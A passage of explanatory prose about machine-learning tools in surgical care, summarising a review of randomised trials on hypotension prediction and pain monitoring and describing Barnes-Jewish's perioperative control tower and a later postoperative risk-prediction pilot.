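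Trials elsewhere have had somewhat more success in changing the signals themselves. *Machine learning augmented interventions in perioperative care*, a review of randomised trials, found that using an index that predicts low blood pressure shortened the time patients spent with it during surgery, and that using a monitor of pain responses lowered pain scores afterwards. It found no significant effect on other clinical outcomes. That result would be expected if low blood pressure were only partly a cause of poor outcomes and partly a sign of other problems, but many such trials are too small to detect a modest benefit.

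Barnes-Jewish has kept the control tower and, according to WashU Outlook's *A watchful eye*, has made it part of a larger Perioperative Innovation Center. The registry entry for a later project there, *Pilot study for postoperative machine learning*, describes a plan to use risk predictions to improve care after surgery. One aim is for the predictions to help clinicians act on the large amount of data from the operating room.
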